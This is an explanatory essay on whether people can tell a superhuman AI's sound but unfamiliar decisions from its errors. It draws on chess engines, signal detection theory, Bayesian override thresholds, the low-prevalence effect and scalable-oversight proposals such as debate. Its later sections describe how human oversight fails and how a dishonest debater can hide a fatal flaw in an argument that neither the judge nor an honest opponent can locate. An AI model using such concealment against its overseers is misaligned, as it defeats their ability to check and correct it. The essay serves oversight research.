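# Can people recognise errors in the unfamiliar decisions of superhuman AI?

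## What it means to recognise an error in a decision you would not have made

Computer programs now make some kinds of decision better than any person can, and chess is the oldest clear case. Programs had overtaken the best human players by 2005, and the gap has since grown so wide that the developers of Stockfish, a leading free chess program, say it is almost impossible to place their program on the human rating scale, because a person would first have to get at least a few wins and draws against it. Such programs sometimes choose moves that no strong player would have considered, including both brilliant moves and plain mistakes.

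Whether people can tell the two apart matters wherever a person has to approve or overrule a stronger system's decisions. Regulators increasingly ask for this kind of oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that the overseers are the people whose imperfections the system was supposed to overcome.

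### Superhuman, unfamiliar, wrong

A system is superhuman at a task if it performs the task better overall than the best people do, but it can still make bad individual decisions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for such decisions in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program of superhuman strength. They gave it pawnless positions in rotated and mirrored forms, which doesn't change who is winning under the rules of chess, and compared its evaluations on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The evaluations were nearly always close, but in about 0.09% of 200,000 positions they differed by more than 0.5. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move that allowed the opponent to force checkmate. After the move, its own estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero, and even a beginner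 can see that two such estimates cannot both be right.

An unfamiliar decision is one that competent people would rarely or never make in the same situation. Chess allows a rough measurement of this. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, took positions from amateurs' online games and checked how often a program picked the move the human had played. Versions of Stockfish did so 33% to 41% of the time, and the best version of Leela 46%. The remaining moves differed from one player's choice, but a move is unfamiliar only if hardly anyone would play it. Many positions offer several reasonable moves, and people disagree with one another too. Even Maia, a program the same researchers trained purely to predict human moves, matched them only about 53% of the time.

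An error is a decision that is worse, by a stated standard, than another that was available. This definition doesn't depend on how the decision looks, so a strange decision can be sound. The famous example is Move 37 in the second game that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Chess composers create such moves on purpose, and Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, automated the process. They scored how counter-intuitive a move was by comparing a chess program's evaluation after a shallow search, which stands in for a player's first impression, with its evaluation after a deep one. A separate test checked that the move was clearly better than every alternative. In one of the resulting puzzles, White leaves both rooks undefended, loses them, and wins with the remaining queen and bishop. Players seem to admire counter-intuitiveness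 for its own sake. Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, trained a network to recognise the moves that people call brilliant. They found that when a strong program rates two moves equally, the network is more likely to pick the one that a weaker program rates lower.

Natural moves can also be wrong. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) gave 17 expert and 17 novice players a problem containing a check that resembled a well-known checkmate pattern. The check was a good move, but a better one was available. Eight players in each group chose the familiar check. In three further problems, the familiar-looking move was a blunder, and every expert avoided it. Four problems are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that experts' sense of what is natural misleads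 them more easily when the loss is small than when it is large.

### Hits and false alarms

A person reviewing a decision can correctly object to an error, correctly accept a sound decision, wrongly object to a sound decision, or miss an error. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to study how well an observer picks a signal out of noise, has names for these four outcomes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to human oversight of AI systems, where the signal is an error by the system.

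| | The person flags the decision | The person accepts the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **The decision is an error** | Hit | Miss |
| **The decision is sound** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The hit rate is the share of errors that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound decisions that the reviewer flags. Suppose a system makes 100 decisions, of which 10 are errors. A reviewer who flags 6 of the errors and 18 of the 90 sound decisions has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%.

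Neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone. A reviewer who objects to every decision catches every error, but also has a false-alarm rate of 100% and hasn't recognised anything. The reviewer's ability to recognise errors shows in the gap between the two rates, while the level of both depends on how suspicious the reviewer has to be before objecting. If the same reviewer is told that missing an error would be very harmful, both rates will probably rise, even though the reviewer is no better at telling errors from sound decisions. A study that reports only how many errors people caught therefore can't show whether they recognised the errors or were just quick to object.

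The two rates also show why unfamiliar decisions are hard to judge. Someone who flags whatever looks strange will do well if the system's errors look stranger than its sound decisions. If both look equally strange, that person's hit rate and false-alarm rate will be the same, which is no better than chance.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Judging a finished decision is only one of the things people mean by understanding or assessing a system, and skill at one does not necessarily carry over to the others.

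Predicting what a system will do is a different task from recognising its errors. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, writing about programs that study people, distinguished asking which move a player should make from asking which move the player will make. The same distinction applies when people study programs. A person who could predict each of Stockfish's moves would still have to work out which of them were mistakes.

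Another is to predict, given the situation and before seeing the system's answer, whether it will succeed. A person can do this without knowing the right answer. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, made such predictions about human players in chess endgames. They computed the share of legal moves in a position that would be blunders, and this crude measure of danger predicted mistakes better than the player's skill did. Raising the share by 0.2 increased the blunder rate more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points, a very large difference in skill. To predict a machine's failures in a similar way, a person would need to know its error profile, meaning where, how often and in what way it tends to fail.

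Then there is the task in the table above: the person sees the situation and the decision, and says whether the decision was sound.

Knowing a better alternative is usually harder still. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) relies on this difference in difficulty. It argues that on questions that cross several specialisms, an expert can often say that a particular option is definitely wrong without being able to say which one is right. Similarly, a chess player can find the reply that refutes a move and still not know what to play instead.

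The difference matters in practice when the person can override the system by replacing its decision with another. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitoring a system from intervening in it, and treats detecting errors as a less demanding goal than synergy, in which the person and the system together outperform either alone. An overseer who detects nearly all of a system's errors could still make the outcome worse by replacing each one with a bigger error.

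### Who decides what was an error?

To score whether someone has recognised an error, a researcher needs ground truth, an independent standard that settles whether the decision was an error. Researchers would ordinarily ask the best people in the field. But Fluri and colleagues call people "poor proxies" for the truth when the system is superhuman, so researchers turn to other standards, all of which can mislead.

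In chess, the most common standard for judging a move is the choice of a stronger engine, a program that plays the game and scores positions. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) measures human moves this way, but acknowledges that the engine's choice need not be the best possible move, only better on average than anything a person would find. Engines save time by discarding most moves without examining them. Stockfish's developers say this is why their engine can overlook some short checkmates that a slower, exhaustive search would find. If the move being judged also comes from an engine, and the two engines are very similar, they may share blind spots that cause the judging engine to score an error as a sound move.

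Solved endgames remove that doubt. Programmers have worked backwards from finished games to compute the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, and stored the results in tables called tablebases. Anderson and colleagues used the six-piece tables and counted a move as an error if and only if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. Engine scores don't support such a clean rule, because an engine may score two moves differently even when they lead to the same result. But the tables don't cover most of a chess game, which is played with far more pieces on the board. The rule also doesn't account for difficulty. If two moves both keep a draw, one may set the opponent problems that most people fail to solve, and many players would call the other move a mistake. Even Sheridan and Reingold's familiar check would not count as an error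 under this rule if it and the better move both won.

Outside games, a formal proof is the closest thing to a tablebase. A program can check each step of a proof written in a suitable language, however odd the reasoning, and the result does not depend on anyone's intuition. The check covers only the statement as written, so if somebody translated the original question into formal language badly, a correct proof answers the wrong question. Most decisions have no comparable check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists short mathematical answers, runnable code and constraint puzzles among the tasks that a program can check easily, and notes that fully open-ended writing often has neither a single right answer nor a rule for checking one.

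People can't always recognise an error by waiting for the outcome. The result of a chess game doesn't show which of forty moves was the bad one, and a player can make a poor move and still beat a weak opponent. Sometimes the outcome can't be observed at all. In an example from Fluri and colleagues, if a court jails a suspect who is predicted to reoffend, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

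Experimenters can avoid these difficulties by planting the error themselves, so that they know where it is. Sheridan and Reingold did something close to this when they built traps into their chess problems. But planted errors may not resemble the ones a system makes on its own, which may be subtler or of another kind. The supposedly sound material may also contain real errors that the researcher overlooked, and the researcher will then record a false alarm when a participant spots one. And because the experimenter decides how many errors to plant, participants may meet them far more often than they would in ordinary use.

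The remaining option is to check decisions against an expert answer key. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a preliminary evaluation of an AI coach for dental hygiene, recommends using a human expert as the reference for its automated graders, but warns that the expert's results may not be completely correct. The problem is worse with a superhuman system, because the key is least reliable where the system's judgment is better than that of the people who wrote it. The key will then mark the system's best decisions as errors. Greater skill does not always prevent errors either. Anderson and colleagues found a few common chess endgame positions in which stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

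Fluri and colleagues' method does not require knowing the right answer. If two verdicts contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, although the contradiction alone does not show which. A system can also be wrong without contradicting itself.

### From an engine score to a blunder

Because so much of the evidence comes from chess, it helps to see how a number on a screen turns into the word "blunder". Engines traditionally score a position in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 means an advantage worth roughly one pawn, and a negative score means a disadvantage. Lichess, a free chess website, converts the score *c*, seen from the player's side, into a percentage chance of winning:

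Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × *c*))

In a level position, with a score of 0, the formula gives the player a 50% chance of winning. If the engine scores the position at −300 after the player's move, the formula gives 25%, a drop of 25 percentage points. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg label a move a blunder if it lowers the player's winning probability by 10 points or more. They took their probabilities from a table of results, not from this formula, but this move would clearly count as a blunder.

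If the player is far ahead, at +1000, and makes a move that brings the score down to +700, the move loses the same 300 centipawns. But the winning chance falls by less than five points, from about 97.5% to about 93%, so the move is not a blunder. From a level position, a loss of only about 110 centipawns is enough to count as a blunder.

Websites, not Stockfish, add these labels. The label depends on the chosen threshold and on whose games the probabilities came from. Lichess used games between players rated around 2300, who are strong but well short of the world's best. Stockfish's developers calibrate their scores on games between equal copies of the program, where a score of zero means an almost certain draw. A slip might make no difference between two engines even if it would substantially reduce a human player's chances of winning.

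### Where the evidence comes from

Probability theory and the theory of computation can show what a weaker judge could achieve in principle, but they provide little evidence of how people actually behave. Records of expert play show how specialists respond to surprises, but they favour famous cases, and commentators often know the result by the time they write. Tests in which chess players choose among suggestions from stronger advisers combine skilled judges with an unusually reliable way to check their answers, but chess is far tidier than most domains.

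Controlled experiments can measure hits and false alarms directly, and can vary one aid at a time, such as an explanation or some experience of where the system fails. They need known right answers, so they often use tasks that people can already do, or systems that are not superhuman. Studies of doctors, judges and other professionals who may override an algorithm involve real stakes, but the right answer is often disputed or unknown. In mathematics a proof can eventually establish the right answer, and in science an experiment sometimes can, but the well-documented cases are few and are not a random sample.

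## Probability theory: what a person's disagreement says about a system that is rarely wrong

When a reviewer objects to a system's decision, either the system or the reviewer may be wrong. Which is more likely depends on both the reviewer's skill and how often the system errs. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these two factors.

Call the base rate of error *e*, the hit rate *h* and the false-alarm rate *f*. Of all the system's decisions, a share *e* × *h* are errors that the reviewer flags, and a share (1 − *e*) × *f* are sound decisions that the reviewer flags anyway. To get the chance that a flagged decision really is an error, divide the share of flagged errors by the share of all flagged decisions:

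P(error | flag) = *eh* / [*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*]

Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example, who flags 60% of errors and 20% of sound decisions, reviews 10,000 decisions from each of three systems.

| The system's error rate | Errors flagged | Sound decisions flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,200 of 2,000 | 1,600 of 8,000 | 43% |
| 2% | 120 of 200 | 1,960 of 9,800 | 6% |
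| 0.2% | 12 of 20 | 1,996 of 9,980 | 0.6% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. The better systems make fewer errors, but the number of false alarms hardly changes.

The reviewer's objections still help in deciding which decisions to examine more closely. A flag multiplies the odds of an error by *h*/*f*, which is 3 for this reviewer, so for the system that errs 2% of the time, the odds rise from 1:49 to 3:49. Acceptance halves the odds, which lowers the chance of an error to about 1%. A flagged decision is therefore nearly six times as likely to be an error as an accepted one. But for flags to be right more often than wrong, a reviewer who catches 60% of this system's errors would have to raise false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of its sound decisions.

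If a second, independent reviewer with the same rates also objects, the chance of an error rises from 6% to about 16%. The increase will usually be smaller, though, because two people with the same training tend to find the same decisions strange.

### When sound decisions look strange

Suppose the system with a 2% error rate often makes sound decisions that no person would make, and the reviewer flags half of all its sound decisions. With the hit rate still at 60%, the reviewer finds the same 120 errors in 10,000 decisions but raises 4,900 false alarms. The chance that a flagged decision is wrong drops from about 6% to about 2.4%, compared with 2% for a decision picked at random.

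Learning which kinds of strangeness are harmless would help the reviewer far more than catching more errors. If the reviewer got the false-alarm rate down to 5% while still catching only 60% of errors, a flag would be right about 20% of the time. The system's errors may look strange too, which should raise the hit rate, but even if the reviewer caught every error without reducing false alarms, a flag would be right only 3.9% of the time.

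### When an override still pays

An objection that is probably mistaken can still be worth acting on. Doctors face a similar problem when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the classic solution. Let *B* be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and *H* the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Treatment pays when the probability of disease is above

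1 / (1 + *B*/*H*)

*B* is the loss that a justified override prevents, and *H* is the loss that a needless one causes. With the 2% system, the example reviewer raises about 16 false alarms for every hit, so acting on every flag reduces the total loss only if *B* is more than about 16 times *H*. The required ratio is about 1.3 for the 20% system and about 166 for the 0.2% system. If the 2% system's strange style raises the reviewer's false-alarm rate to 50%, the required ratio rises from about 16 to about 41.

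*B* is easy to overestimate because it depends on what the person does instead. Djulbegovic and colleagues also calculate a version of the threshold by dividing the harm of a treatment by the product of its efficacy and the damage the disease would do. An equally harmful treatment that prevents half as much of the damage therefore needs twice as high a probability of disease to be worth giving.

Whether an override is worthwhile also depends on how good the replacement decision is. Suppose an error causes a loss of 20 units, a needless override causes a loss of 1, and the reviewer overrides all 2,080 flagged decisions of the 2% system. If the replacements fully correct the 120 errors, the overrides prevent 2,400 units of loss and cause 1,960. If the replacements recover only half the loss from the errors, the overrides prevent 1,200 units and still cause 1,960, so the reviewer would have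 done better not to override. If the replacement is worse than the error, the override is not justified, however likely an error is.

People do sometimes override a system needlessly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a study in which cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public received AI advice on an identification task. Both groups discounted correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a similar tendency in research on automated diagnosis, where people rely more on a system as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants.

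Still, the threshold can be very low when the error would be disastrous. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which can kill quickly, so clinicians may treat it even when it is not very probable. They want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

Suppose a system decides whether a reservoir can safely stay full through the spring, and 0.2% of its decisions to keep it full are errors. Lowering the water needlessly wastes $1 million, while failing to lower it when necessary causes $300 million of flood damage. If the example reviewer objects, the chance of an error is only 0.6%, but the expected saving from lowering the water is about $1.8 million, so the operator should lower it, even though such objections are wrong 99.4% of the time. If the reviewer doesn't object, the chance is 0.1% and the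 expected saving is $300,000, so the operator should leave the water alone. This reasoning works only when just one of the choices risks disaster. If lowering the reservoir could itself flood a town downstream, the operator would have to weigh two small chances of disaster, and a weak signal might not be enough to tell which was greater.

A less drastic response to a flag is to check the decision before overriding it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when checking saves time on a short financial brief. Checking every line takes 27 minutes, at three minutes a line, and a missed error wastes ten hours, so a full check is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 27 minutes out of 600, or 4.5%. If the same times applied to each decision of the system with a 2% error rate, checking every decision would waste time, but checking the flagged ones, of which 6% are errors, would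 be worthwhile. The paper tested an AI reviewer, not people. The reviewer checked more as the stated error rate rose, but not in the way the theory prescribes.

### Expecting a stronger player to win

A person can have good reason to defer to a strong system without following its reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, makes this point in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. Suppose the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster. An amateur watching would guess the same move for either player in any given position, because amateurs can only guess the move that looks best to them. The amateur can still confidently expect Kasparov to win.

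This combination of becoming less sure of an agent's actions and more sure of the outcome is called Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of portraying characters more intelligent than their author. *Vingean uncertainty* explains it with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did. Its programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves, though they still knew it would try to win.

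The page then describes a second player, RandomBlue. On each turn you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to play each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If RandomBlue plays a move you thought very unlikely, the move is probably bad, but if Deep Blue plays it, the move is probably better than you realised. You should interpret the same surprise differently because of what you know about each player, just as the same flag meant different things in different rows of the table.

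Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* takes deference further. It calls an agent efficient relative to you in a domain if it never makes a real error there that you can systematically predict. An ordinary chess player should treat a modern chess program as efficient and assume it will make no mistake that the player can recognise as one. The player's hit rate would then be no higher than the false-alarm rate, and a flag would carry no information. But Arbital does not extend this to people in general, and says chess programs are not yet so strong that every apparent mistake must be a good move. Even for ordinary players, the assumption is a rule of thumb, since a beginner could spot the contradiction in Leela's evaluations before and after its rook move.

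Deference also has conditions, which Yudkowsky's essay explains using the example of a friend driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict a single turn, but you can predict that you will arrive, though only if you know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, plans well enough to get you there and knows the city. If your friend thinks you are flying from a different airport, you will miss the plane even if they choose every turn well. If your friend has never driven in this city, an unexpected turn may be a mistake.

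A system's error rate is likewise measured in particular situations and against a particular goal, and it may not hold if either changes. If a system that errs 0.2% of the time in familiar conditions errs 20% of the time in new ones, the chance that the example reviewer's flag is right rises from 0.6% to 43%. Even a one-in-twenty chance that conditions have changed raises it to about 3.5%, six times what it would be if the reviewer were sure that nothing had changed. Most of that 3.5% comes from the possibility that conditions have changed.

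People may not notice such a change. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy fell from 90% in the first block of ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Only six participants reported noticing the decline without a prompt. Participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% to 58%. Some participants also classified each sound before seeing the advice, and their unaided judgments did not get worse.

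The AI here was not superhuman, and the whole decline took 40 recordings, so the result may not apply to slower changes. But it shows how much the assumed error rate matters. The example reviewer's flag would be right 11% of the time at the 4% error rate the participants assumed, but 75% of the time at the 50% rate the system reached in the third block.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

So far the reviewer's hit and false-alarm rates have stayed fixed as errors became rarer, but real people's rates change. In visual search experiments, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, they miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that miss rates can rise from 10% to 30% or 40% when targets become rarer and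 nothing else changes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a more extreme case in a game where players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on how people detect rare targets. When targets were rare, people did not reliably become worse at telling them from other items, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. This shift was very large (1.8 standard deviations), though the true figure may be smaller because the largest shifts tended to come from small studies, a common sign of publication bias.

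The shift was also larger when the experimenters told people after every trial whether they were right. Reviewers of a superhuman system rarely get such prompt feedback, so they may shift less than people in the laboratory. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and begin to count doubtful examples when true ones become rarer.

Demanding more evidence when errors are rare is partly sensible. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies signal detection theory to people who check an AI's work. In their model, the best threshold for flagging an item is the odds that the item is sound, multiplied by a ratio of payoffs. When errors are rarer, those odds are higher, so the threshold is higher too.

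In the standard bell-curve version of the theory, the example reviewer could become more reluctant to flag decisions, with no change in ability, and flag 40% of errors and 9% of sound decisions. With the 2% system, about 8% of flags would be correct instead of 6%, but 120 errors in 10,000 decisions would go unflagged instead of 80. That may be a good trade when errors do little harm, and a terrible one for the reservoir.

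The low-prevalence effect doesn't seem to be entirely a sensible trade-off. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. Expertise doesn't prevent the effect, which researchers have also found in radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

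Pooling several people's answers can worsen the tendency to miss rare targets, which *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found in crowds as well as individuals. In one condition, where 10% of cases were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets and the crowd missed an even larger share, because a vote amplifies whichever answer most people give.

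*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that the same thing will happen when the rare target is a machine's error, and that verifying AI output could therefore take more effort as the output improves, but it offers no test. The closest experiments are on automation. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that after about 20 minutes people noticed far fewer failures of an automated system if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures very efficiently, and reliability made no difference. This suggests that people missed failures more because their attention was divided than because failures were rare.

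A later experiment, *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, had people watch for one failure in a 30-minute session. When they also had other tasks to do, more of them caught it in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the work by hand. These results loosely fit the low-prevalence effect. But the operators were looking for malfunctions, whereas someone reviewing an unfamiliar decision may see an error without recognising it as one.

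### Errors that come in clusters

Real systems' errors tend to cluster. Superhuman Go programs, for example, misjudge certain encircled groups of stones. So even if a system is rarely wrong and people's objections usually are, it doesn't follow that people should stop objecting, because that conclusion assumes every decision is equally likely to be an error.

Suppose that 5% of the 2% system's decisions belong to a recognisable kind, and that this kind contains four-fifths of its errors. In 10,000 decisions, that makes 160 errors among 500 decisions of the risky kind and 40 errors among the other 9,500. The example reviewer, with the same 60% and 20% as before, now gets very different results in the two groups:

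| Kind of decision | Error rate | Hits | False alarms | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky kind | 32% | 96 | 68 | 59% |
| All others | 0.4% | 24 | 1,892 | 1.3% |

A reviewer who objected only to risky decisions would lose 24 correct objections but avoid 1,892 false alarms. The 6% average describes neither group, and a policy based on it would dismiss objections to risky decisions, which are more likely right than wrong.

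*PANDIA*, a study of an AI model that assesses pain in newborn babies, found clusters of this sort. Of the model's 231 errors, just over half involved extremely premature babies or medical conditions such as sedation that mask the signs of pain. A nurse could recognise both. To work out how much more weight a nurse's objection deserves in those cases, we would also need to know what share of all the babies fell into these two groups.

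Reviewers are also easier to motivate when errors cluster. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as an AI's errors become rarer. Oversight costs less when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail, so an organisation may do better with a system that is predictably weak at some tasks than with one equally reliable at all of them.

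The reviewer still has to judge the cases in the cluster independently. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. At that error rate, the example reviewer's objections would be right about 83% of the time. But people who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

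People can also misjudge where a system's errors cluster. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) found that people judge an AI by what humans find hard, and treat its failures on tasks that humans find easy as especially informative about its overall performance. Someone who reasons this way may watch a system most closely on problems that people find hard, and miss errors concentrated on problems that seem too easy to check.

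## Complexity theory: when a weaker judge can check a stronger decision-maker

So far the reviewer has had only the decision itself to judge, but a system can also supply material that makes its decision easier to check. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, shows when such material lets a weak judge check a much stronger decision-maker.

### Answers that come with a certificate

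Most people would need a while to find the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. The two factors are a certificate, which is extra material that lets a weaker judge check a result with little work. The judge doesn't need to be able to find the factors or know how someone else found them.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof, called a certificate, that a computer can check in polynomial time. Most theorists believe that NP is larger than P, which would mean that checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it.

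Some chess moves have certificates too. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of a program that justifies a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. The proof has to cover every legal reply. If the opponent has only one each time, a beginner can follow the whole proof, but if the opponent has three each time, it contains 3^11, or about 177,000, lines of play.

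### Why most moves have none

Most good chess moves don't force checkmate, but they leave the player with an adequate answer to whatever the opponent does, at every turn until the end of the game. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) point out that only someone about as strong as AlphaZero, a superhuman program for Go and chess, can directly judge a Go move it recommends.

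A much simpler game might last 40 moves, with two choices at each. It would have 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible final positions. A proof that the first player can win needs only one good choice for each of that player's turns, but it must cover both choices at each of the opponent's 20 turns, so it still contains about a million lines.

But if two strong players disagree about who is winning, they can play the game out. Each picks the moves that best support their case, so the dispute follows a single line of 40 moves, and even a novice can see at the end who won.

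The reliability of the result depends on how well both sides play. A perfect player will win a won position against anyone, but a false claim that a position is won is exposed only if the opponent finds the right replies. A second copy of Leela would probably have punished the rook move described earlier, since Leela's own evaluation fell sharply as soon as the move was played. But two copies of a program can share a blind spot, so the game may end without either copy exploiting the mistake.

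### A program with one bad position

A weak player can also use this method with a single program. Lipton and Regan's *Playing Chess With the Devil* imagines a simplified chess without draws, and a program that plays it perfectly except in one position, where it turns a win into a loss. If there were a trillion positions, testing a million at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the error. But Alice, a weak player who relies on the program, only needs to know whether the position in front of her is the bad one.

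She can have the program play a trial game against itself after each of her legal moves. If her side loses after the recommended move but wins after some other move, she plays the other move. Otherwise she follows the recommendation. If the program's one error is in the current position, it plays perfectly everywhere else, so the trial games give the right results and show her a winning move. If she switches when the recommendation was not an error, her position was already lost, so switching does no harm. With 30 legal moves and 80 further moves in each trial game, the program chooses about 2,400 moves, which is little work for a computer.

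The method works because the program is perfect everywhere else. If it makes two errors, one in Alice's position and one in a trial game, the second can hide the first. Lipton and Regan think Alice can still cope if correct play leads from one bad position to the other, but she would have to run trial games from every position along the way. They have no method that is certain to work for two unrelated errors, and a real program makes many more errors than that. If it erred independently on 0.2% of its moves, about 15% of 80-move trial games would contain at least one error.

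### Debate between two experts

Irving and colleagues extended the idea of playing out a dispute to questions other than games. In their proposal, called debate, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and one system's win is the other's loss. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of objections, rather than compare every destination in every respect.

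Their main theoretical result shows how much debate helps a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work. Alone, the judge can decide the problems in P. With one adviser who supplies certificates, the judge can decide those in NP. With two opposed debaters and a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the question, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and they include perfect play in any competitive game of polynomial length.

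For example, suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She must also state how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to her total, so at least one of them is false. Bob points to a false one, Alice gives counts for each half of that range, and they continue. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

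The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and that the judge applies a fixed rule without mistakes. Optimal play matters because Bob has to know which half contains the false count. If he challenges a true count, Alice can defend it honestly and win, even though her total is wrong.

Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy when the judge is a person. Debate works in practice only if lies are harder to tell than to refute. They treat whether this is true as an empirical question, which researchers have since tested with human judges. They also worry that judges may cling to what they already believe or fail to follow a long debate. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, the judge might have to rule on an inference full of unfamiliar words. The judge can sometimes do this, because a person can check that a conclusion follows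 from agreed premises without knowing what all the terms mean.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports one small experiment, in which the judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels. The liar had to commit to one false answer in advance, and did much better without that restriction.

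*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that the judge has to read very little if the debaters are powerful enough. The proof uses cross-examination, in which Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob has to find any faulty step, and the judge checks only the step he points to. For a computation of about a million elementary logical operations, the judge reads at most 23 bits, 20 to identify the step and three to check it.

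### Flaws that neither side can find

An honest debater often can't point out the flaw in a dishonest argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people about physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime picks a suitable number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number.

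The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, nearly every step the judge checks will be right. If one step in 200 is wrong and there is time to check ten, the judge has a 5% chance of finding the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example itself would defeat debate, because the dishonest argument looks so different from an honest one. They found no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments in physics. The honest physics arguments were also long and fragile. Two of them had around 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a basic claim to side with the honest debater.

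Experts can also know things that they can't easily argue for. As Barnes and Christiano note, an expert may be justified by long experience in being 90% sure of an answer, yet be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check in a reasonable time. Similarly, a chess program may evaluate a quiet position correctly even when no short line of play would convince a weaker player.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

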